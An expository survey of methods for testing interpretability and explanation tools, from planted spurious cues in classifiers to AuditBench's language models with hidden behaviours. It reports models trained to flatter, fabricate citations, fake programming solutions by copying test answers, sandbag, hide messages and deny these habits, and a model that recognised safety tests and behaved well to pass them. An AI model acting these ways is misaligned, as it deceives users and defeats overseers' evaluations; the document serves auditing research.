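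Suppose the bank wants to know whether a tool would reveal that a credit model relies on something irrelevant. Its developers could change the training records so that one branch appears to have refused every applicant, train a model on them, and give the model to colleagues who don't know about the change. The tool helps if colleagues with it identify the branch more often than those without it.

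### Early designs

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, describe four versions of the test:

- The investigator looks at one flawed model and says what it relies on and whether to trust it.
- The investigator sees two models, only one of them flawed, and picks the better one.
- The investigator suggests changes, and the researchers measure how much the repaired model improves.
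- The researchers corrupt some of the training data, for example by giving 10% of the examples the wrong label, and count how many of those examples the investigator finds.

In the wolf and husky experiment, students had to diagnose a single flawed model. *Why Should I Trust You?* also reports experiments in which people compared and repaired models. In the first, people with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from the two classifiers of postings about Christianity and atheism, with 100 people for each type of explanation. Most chose the classifier that did better on new websites, but nobody chose without seeing explanations, so the result does not show how much the explanations helped. In the second, similar volunteers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes of volunteers' time per classifier, and the retrained classifiers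 did much better on the new websites.

A planted flaw only works as a test if the model has learned it. Idahl and colleagues recommend checking this by running the model on unaltered data, where a model that relies on the false cue should do much worse. They also want the flaw to look natural. Some earlier researchers added the word "text" to positive film reviews and "video" to negative ones, which produced odd sentences that a reader could spot without any tool. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data. The remaining reviews read normally, but a model trained on them did no better than chance (47.5%) on test reviews containing "movie", so it had learned the false cue.

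Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained that word, so a developer who read explanations for a few randomly chosen reviews would probably miss the problem. Many experiments show people only the cases where the flaw appears, which makes the tool look more useful than it would be in practice.

### When nobody names the cue

In the early experiments, people often knew roughly what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, made the task a little harder. They trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier then sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. Feature attributions correctly highlighted the background.

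The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a classifier for sale. The median rating for the flawed classifier was 2, 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method. Most people noticed that the highlighted region was not the one they expected, but some still recommended the model. They were less willing to recommend a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The attributions would not have helped much, since they looked similar whether or not a training example had the right label.

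*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) then tested directly whether it matters that people know the cue. The researchers planted three false cues: a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to an image made it switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched at most 10% of the time.

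In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown alongside the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
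|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores were the only type of explanation that led people to reject the flawed model, and they did so only when people had been given a warning. These scores measure how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so they mainly help users who already have a suspicion.

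Feature attributions and concept scores lowered the unwarned group's rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, while the sound model's rating stayed at 4. But a 3 means the tester is undecided, which is not enough to stop a faulty product. Influential training examples left people undecided about every model, including the sound one.

When Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations by computer, they also found that the attributions often highlighted the hospital tag in a model that ignored it, which would lead a developer to look for a fault that does not exist. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task.

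### Repairing the fault

A developer also has to fix the flaws she finds, and a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad repair. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, worked with image classifiers that first score a picture for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach" and then use those scores to classify it. Six users reviewed the concepts and removed any that seemed irrelevant to the task.

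One test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. The researchers measured accuracy on the group of pictures where each model did worst, since a model that relies on backgrounds will fail on birds in unusual places. One model started at 25.8% on its worst group. After users removed the suspicious concepts, its worst-group accuracy fell to an average of 13.9%, probably because it had few concepts and relied heavily on the ones removed. Ordinary retraining raised this to 33.2%, but the model learned new background concepts, such as water and bamboo, in place of the old ones. Enouen and Galhotra's method, which reweights the training pictures and alters some of them to break the link between background and bird type, reached 51.9%. Results varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for both removal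 and the new method.

A test that measured only detection would have counted all six users as successful if they had named the right concepts. The accuracy figures show that a developer who acted on the diagnosis could still end up with a worse model.

### AuditBench

The planted flaws described so far were false cues in classifiers. In a system that acts or converses, the flaw may be a goal or a habit. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) suggest training several game-playing agents to pursue different goals and asking people which goal a particular agent has.

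AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues first published in February 2026, is the largest test of this kind for language models. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include always flattering the user, making up citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is writing programs that only appear to solve impossible problems, because the model has copied in the answers to the visible tests.

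The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways: they trained some models on example conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then gave each model further training, in a weaker or a stronger form, to make it less likely to admit to the behaviour. Combining the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two strengths of further training gives 56 models. The main results use versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model.

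The investigator is also an AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also has a tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it must stop and make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any of the guesses is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each model and configuration, more than 11,000 times in all.

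Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, because an investigator that always listed flattery would catch the flattering models without learning anything about them. This is one reason the comparison with the investigator that has no tool matters more than the success rate.

| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
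| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus replies from a copy of the model pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and return all the results to the investigator. None of them examines the model's internals. The same techniques did not help when the investigator had to come up with the prompts itself.

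Five tools used the model's internals. Some translate its activations (the numbers that the network computes as it processes text) into words or labelled features, and others change the activations to steer its replies. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker reluctance training, but the rate stayed at about 34% on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models given the stronger reluctance training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

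The success of the best tool, continuing texts, also depended on how the researchers planted the flaw. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two sets of models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. This makes sense, since a model trained on documents that describe its behaviour may reproduce them when asked to continue a document. On the hardest set, which combined example conversations with the stronger reluctance training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat.

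A developer does not know which of these sets a real model resembles. If the researchers had used only documents, they could have reported that their tool finds more than four in five hidden behaviours.

### Good evidence and failed investigations

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, because full runs were too expensive to do for every design. In one quicker test, they told a language model what the hidden behaviour was and asked whether each piece of the tool's output was strong evidence for it. In another, they put all the output into a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

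**The investigator underuses the tool or uses it badly.** In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue a text, it never did. When it could supply the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. Generating the prompts automatically solved much of this problem.

**Noisy output distracts the investigator.** When the investigator had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as when it had chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those questions to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which had nothing to do with most of the planted behaviours. Petri helped with models that defer to users who are wrong, raising the investigator's successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But on models that withhold help to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Pushing a model towards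 honesty caused a similar problem, because the model often admitted to faults it did not have.

**Recognising the right answer is easier than thinking of it.** One tool reported that a model's activations involved "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". That is a strong clue to someone who already knows that the model fakes its solutions to programming problems. The investigator did not know this, and asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the investigator took this for ordinary flattery.

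The last cause matters most for measurement because it affects any test in which the judge knows the answer. A researcher who already knows that a classifier relies on snow will find a heat map of snow very informative, but the developer who needs the tool does not know what the classifier relies on.

The gap also appears in later work. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that makes models describe their own hidden behaviours. With it, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%) described their behaviour correctly at least once. But the investigator succeeded in only 59% of runs, because it had to pick the correct description out of many wrong ones. In a separate test of the add-on, two models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33.0% of answers, but AuditBench models without this fault also reported it in 15.8% of answers.

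Shenoy and colleagues report that the next best tool reached 53%, which would give them a six-point lead. The current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the true lead may be closer to one point.

Tools can still make a large difference in some cases. In one set of models that argue against AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a tool that lists the features active inside the model, it found the behaviour in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. But with three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, and two of those tools did not use the model's internals. If only the feature tool had been demonstrated, the result would have looked like strong evidence for the value of reading internals.

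### Models that may lack their planted flaw

These results assume that each model has the behaviour the researchers tried to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of the Llama models showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Kane, Jiao and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) and found that only 7 met it.

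They set two conditions in advance. When given prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than the original model by a margin that was clearly above 20 percentage points. The six models that failed were supposed to do the following:

- flatter the user
- defer to users who are wrong
- promote themselves
- favour Russia's interests
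- hide messages about AI welfare in data they generate
- write exploitable reward functions (the scoring rules used to train other AI systems)

This does not overturn the main AuditBench results. Kane and colleagues screened only smaller versions based on another model, Qwen3-14B, that had been trained on conversations and given the stronger reluctance training. The Llama models may be better. The standard may also be too strict for behaviours that are meant to be subtle, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests. A flattering model could also fail because the original model flatters people too.

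Still, if a model lacks its planted flaw, the benchmark marks an investigator wrong for correctly finding nothing. The highest possible score is then below 100% by an unknown amount. Other researchers already rely on the Qwen versions. *WaXup* (2026), for example, uses all 56 to test another method of training models to report their own behaviours. Idahl and colleagues' advice to verify each flaw applies here too. Checking only that a model shows the flaw "more than the original model" seems too weak for a benchmark that counts each model as a clear success or failure.

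Conversely, an investigator may report a real problem and get no credit for it, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that the original Llama model already had.

### Planted and natural flaws

Even a well-planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained to have some unusual property. They ran each model, before and after that training, on unrelated web text and compared the activations on the first five tokens. The difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". Compared with an AI investigator that could only chat with the models, one with this information did more than twice as well at identifying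 the general purpose of the training and over 30 times as well at identifying the details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended property less well. They warn that models trained so narrowly may be poor substitutes for models given ordinary, broad training.

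Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit. They did mix ordinary conversations into the training data of half the models, and tools that read a model's internals helped less with those models. This fits the idea that such tools benefit from traces that natural flaws might not leave, but the two halves of the benchmark also differ in other ways.

Natural flaws may also be more closely connected than planted ones. Shenoy and colleagues tried their add-on on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model had dozens of related habits that all served this aim. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the add-on and 2 without it, but it never mentioned the aim. A developer with that list could correct the 16 habits without removing their common cause. Each model in AuditBench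 has only one planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show whether a tool would find a common cause.

One way around the problem is to use natural faults that have already been found. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. Another group's large automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while letting only a small part of the model change, on the theory that a model picks up a behaviour faster if it already has it. When 5% of the trainable numbers could change, the false claims reached 64% of their level under unrestricted training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

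This is useful evidence from a fault that nobody planted, but the developer must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it to use the method. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a real fault, and they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic investigation. Any collection of known natural faults will also leave out the ones nobody has found, which are the ones a developer most needs help with.

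### AI investigators and human developers

Researchers use AI investigators because a person who has learned the answer cannot take the test again, and few people are qualified to take it. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with human teams. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, teams that could only converse with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. These experiments are closer to a developer's real work, but four teams are far too few to rank 13 configurations.

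Sheshadri and colleagues did not give people the same tools and models, so it is unclear whether the tools would rank in the same order by how much they help people. The order might differ because a developer knows what her model is for and what data went into it, and she can follow a lead for a week, whereas the AI investigator stops after 25,000 tokens. But she would read hundreds of model outputs less patiently, so large batches of prompts might help her less. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. That could change the ranking, because the best tools in AuditBench mostly do work that a better investigator could do without them.

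Like the AI investigator, people can probably see the evidence and still fail to draw the right conclusion. Some of those who rated the bird and dog classifier recommended it even though they saw that it was relying on the background.

There is less evidence about what developers do with these tools at work. Idahl and colleagues cite a 2020 study of companies by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that engineers and scientists were the main users of explanations and mostly used them for debugging. That shows demand for the tools, but not that they find faults. Continued use is also weak evidence that they do, because many practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey did not know how to check an explanation.

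When Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, the raw output of the tools that read a model's internals was too long and noisy for the investigator to use. They had to add several stages of filtering, which they adjusted by trial and error on 12 models whose hidden behaviours they knew. A developer looking for an unknown fault has no known behaviours to adjust the filters against, unless she first plants some flaws herself.

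Adebayo and colleagues (2022) give narrower advice, which fits their experimental results. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue should choose inputs that contain the cue and compute the attribution for the answer they think it triggers. For the X-ray model, the developer would take images with the hospital tag and compute attributions for the diagnosis associated with it. Because attributions can also highlight a tag that the model ignores, the developer should then add the tag to other images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

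## Tests of whether an explanation predicts what a model will do

The developer adds a hospital tag to new X-rays to check a prediction. If the model relies on the tag, its diagnosis should change. Researchers can test explanations this way without knowing why a model behaves as it does, because they only have to observe what it does. The test also suits people other than developers. A user wants to foresee how a system will act in unfamiliar cases, and Bob wants to know whether the bank would still refuse him if he had a longer credit history.

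Weller suggests checking whether people understand a system by having them explain it to someone new to it, who then takes the test in their place. If these newcomers do better than people who received no explanation, the explanation must have conveyed something useful. He also mentions a more demanding test, in which people try to recreate the whole system with expert help.

Most researchers test an explanation by asking for predictions. In forward simulation, people use the explanation to predict the model's output. In a test of counterfactual simulatability, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model would do if the input were different. This makes it harder for an explanation to pass just by revealing the answer. For example, "The bank refused Bob because he is a poor risk" lets anyone predict the refusal, but it doesn't help them predict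 whether the bank would still refuse Bob if he paid off a debt.

Both tests need a comparison with observers who get no explanation. If a bank's model refuses 90% of applicants, someone who always predicts refusal will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model.

### Fully and partly correct explanations

If faithfulness scores are a good proxy for usefulness, people should predict a model's behavior better when its explanations are more faithful. Earlier studies mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or compared tools that also differed in other ways, such as visual clutter. Many used photographs, which people can often classify without help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the correctness of the explanation, in a task where intuition was little help.

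They generated jagged curves of 200 points and added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a random 30-point stretch of each. The rest of the curve had ups and downs of similar size, so the added feature was hard to find by eye. A heat map marked the stretch that had supposedly decided the AI's answer. The marked position gave no clue to the class, so participants still had to look at the shape of the curve there.

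The researchers assigned the classes themselves and presented them as an AI's decisions, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it wrong by an exact amount. To make an explanation 70% correct, they shifted the heat map until 70% of it covered the relevant part of the curve and the rest covered an irrelevant part next to it.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw explanations at one of four levels of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, learning the right answer after each one, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

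| Correctness of the explanations | Participants | Mean accuracy on test curves | Participants who named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The result for 85% correct explanations was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with fully correct ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Baer and colleagues think that real explanation tools could plausibly differ by about 15 percentage points in correctness. A developer choosing between two tools with slightly different faithfulness scores therefore still doesn't know whether the difference matters to users.

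Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold above 70%. But people at 70% may already have been so close to guessing that they had little room to get worse. Accuracy fell by similar amounts between 100% and 85% (6.6 points) and between 85% and 70% (8.1 points), which would also fit a steady decline that stops near chance.

Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near 50%. With explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. So faithful explanations seem to have been necessary for high accuracy in this task, but they were not enough for more than half of the people who received them.

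Predicting well was also different from knowing the rule. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the right rule when asked what pattern the AI used, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to react to the shape under the heat map without being able to describe it. The reverse happened too: 17 people with 85% correct explanations named the right rule, but 9 of them scored below 80%. (These comparisons were exploratory, and short written answers are hard to classify.)

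A user who can accurately predict what a model will do can manage with a wrong idea of why it does it, at least while new cases resemble old ones, but a developer looking for a fault needs to understand why the model behaves as it does.

Asking people whether they understood would have been a poor substitute for testing them. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% in the two groups that did barely better than guessing.

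The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a 70% correct heat map is useless or draws attention away from the right place. The heat maps also erred in only one way, by sliding along the curve. A real tool's errors might be scattered or consistently favour certain features, and people might cope with those better or worse.

### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

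Language models make many odd mistakes, and researchers can look for the cause by editing the prompt and running the model again. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this process with a system called CHIVE, which produces thousands of test questions about behaviour that nobody deliberately built into the model.

In one example, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called `randomNum`. The function takes two numbers, `max` and `min`, picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than `max`, then adds `min`. Given 10 and 2, it picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said the result would lie between 2 and 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

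The investigator, another AI, then renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. The code still did the same thing, but Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

CHIVE finds such cases by running a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out surprising behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. It then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses for each, while another model counts how often the behaviour occurs. An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

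CHIVE turns the results into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It labels a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. It discards claims in between because random variation among 30 responses could put them on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims concern other possible causes that the investigator thought worth testing, so they are hard to dismiss at a glance.

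These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion about the cause, but language models do filter the claims. They remove claims that have a vague mechanism, an edit that changed several things at once, or a result that did not repeat. After filtering and balancing, 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma remained. The main result was the same without the filters.

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations (its internal numbers):

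- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen word.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features, each with a short label.

An AI predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had either the conversation alone or up to five uses of one tool as well. The score in the table is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

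| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. Tests on a second model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result. The result also didn't change when Claude could use each tool more times, or when another AI spent a night improving the prompts and settings.

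The tools did affect the predictors' answers. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name. It predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

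The descriptions helped in another case, where Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot write text. They gave no sign that Gemma distinguished such models from ones that can, so the predictor correctly inferred that a reminder to reply in natural language would not change the recommendation.

Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because the predictor became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. The tool's output usually described the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 3 of a sample of 479 true claims.

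Tools of this kind have done better on models with planted behaviours, including some in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the traces that narrow training leaves in the activations. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, so it is available to the predictor without the tool.

CHIVE tests whether a tool can distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one, but not whether it could suggest the right one in the first place, which was a major difficulty for the AI investigator in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for natural behaviour. They took four published cases in which researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the cause among its first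 three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and they may all be easier than the cases developers most need help with.

### Language models' accounts of their own answers

A language model can also tell people why it gave an answer. Two studies from early 2026 tested whether such explanations help others predict the model's behaviour, and their conclusions seem at first to differ.

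*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on records from seven datasets and explained its answers. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will soon quit. Five AI predictors then saw a similar record and predicted the model's answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

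The study's measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. A rise from 50% to 56% would give an NSG of only 12%. An NSG of 100% means that explanations allow perfect prediction, 0% means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they mislead the predictor on average. The measure is noisy when accuracy without explanations is already high, because the denominator is small.

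Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Models give inconsistent answers, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers measured an NSG of 35.6% and estimated that the highest possible was 77.8%.

A good average can still include bad explanations. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one to 42.8% on diabetes.

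*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included human predictors. Twenty-eight people saw general-knowledge questions with GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of each question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which would be an NSG of about 5%. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

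This combination is worrying for anyone who wants explanations to help users know when they can predict a system's behaviour. A two-point gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, and some of those might come from looking at the question again.

The gain also depended on how the researchers had altered the question:

| Change to the question | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
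|---|---|---|---|
| Adding context | "Is this animal a good pet?" now specifies a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term | A car becomes a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Reversing a premise | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Changing a quantity word | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| New question by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
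| New question by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

The participants' notes give some idea of why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One participant read that a programme provides free lunches to eligible pupils and inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. But explanations often omitted the condition that had changed. Some misled people with an irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly assumed that it showed how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

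The two studies disagree less than it seems, because both found that a model's explanations help other models predict it. Hong and Roth tested AI predictors as well as people, and the AI predictors gained far more, about 31 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. Some of this gain may come from explanations making the AI predictors more willing to guess, because they could apparently decline to answer. Only people gained little, and Mayne and colleagues did not test people.

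AI predictors may not be reliable substitutes for people in these tests. In Hong and Roth's study, the AI predictor agreed with the human on only about 60% of the questions both answered, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

The altered inputs probably account for another part of the difference. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the original and altered records came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. An explanation that mentions a patient's chest pain and age is likely to apply to a similar patient. The answer to an altered general-knowledge question may depend on facts that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation states that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, you need to know what weight it would give for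 a dollar bill.

The results for records are more relevant to Bob, since a loan application is also a record with a fixed set of features. But Hong and Roth's study gives little reason to expect that a person like Bob would gain as much as an AI would.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer to the original question. This lowered the NSG in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from a range of 30.2–35.9% to 28.0–33.2%. They see the drop as evidence of self-knowledge, and it may be, but about nine tenths of the gain remained. Much of the gain may come from a reminder of what any competent model would consider when diagnosing heart disease.

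Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same CHIVE claims about one of them, then tested both on new claims about that model. They repeated this with claims about the other model, and neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. The two findings could both be right, because Karvonen and colleagues' models answered yes or no after special training, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models wrote explanations without such training.

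Training a model to predict how edits affect its own behaviour worked, and the skill carried over to new sources of prompts. Training models to write better explanations was less successful. On new CHIVE cases, the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### The dispute over proxy tasks

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by making the edit and seeing what happens. The task is a proxy for harder questions, and researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from success on a proxy.

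*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a team studying the internal workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, which is an objective task that gives feedback from experiments and tracks progress towards the real goal. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make you believe that you had got closer to that goal.

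This view came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which they spent much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations with few features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a smaller reconstruction error meant or how small it had to be. They learned more from testing concrete predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few of these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

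They also describe a success, in which researchers at Anthropic repaired a broken safety test without fully understanding the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

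Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if no other account of the model's internals would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

Suppose a tool helps a regulator predict a credit model's decisions about last year's applicants. The tool reports that the model relies on income, but the model actually relies on postcode. Richer and poorer applicants lived in different postcodes, so both explanations predict last year's decisions equally well. If the bank expands to a city where rich and poor share postcodes, the regulator's predictions will fail, and she will also have missed a possible source of discrimination. To find the problem earlier, she needed to test the explanation on applicants for whom income and postcode would lead to different decisions,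 rather than on more applicants from the old areas.

Joshi and colleagues think the sparse-autoencoder classifiers failed because the training data had not determined which features would still work on new data, so good results on familiar data gave no assurance. Nanda and colleagues would presumably reply that they discovered this by trying a proxy task. The two positions are compatible to that extent, because Nanda and colleagues recommend testing tools on tasks, while Joshi and colleagues specify what a task must include before anyone generalises from it.

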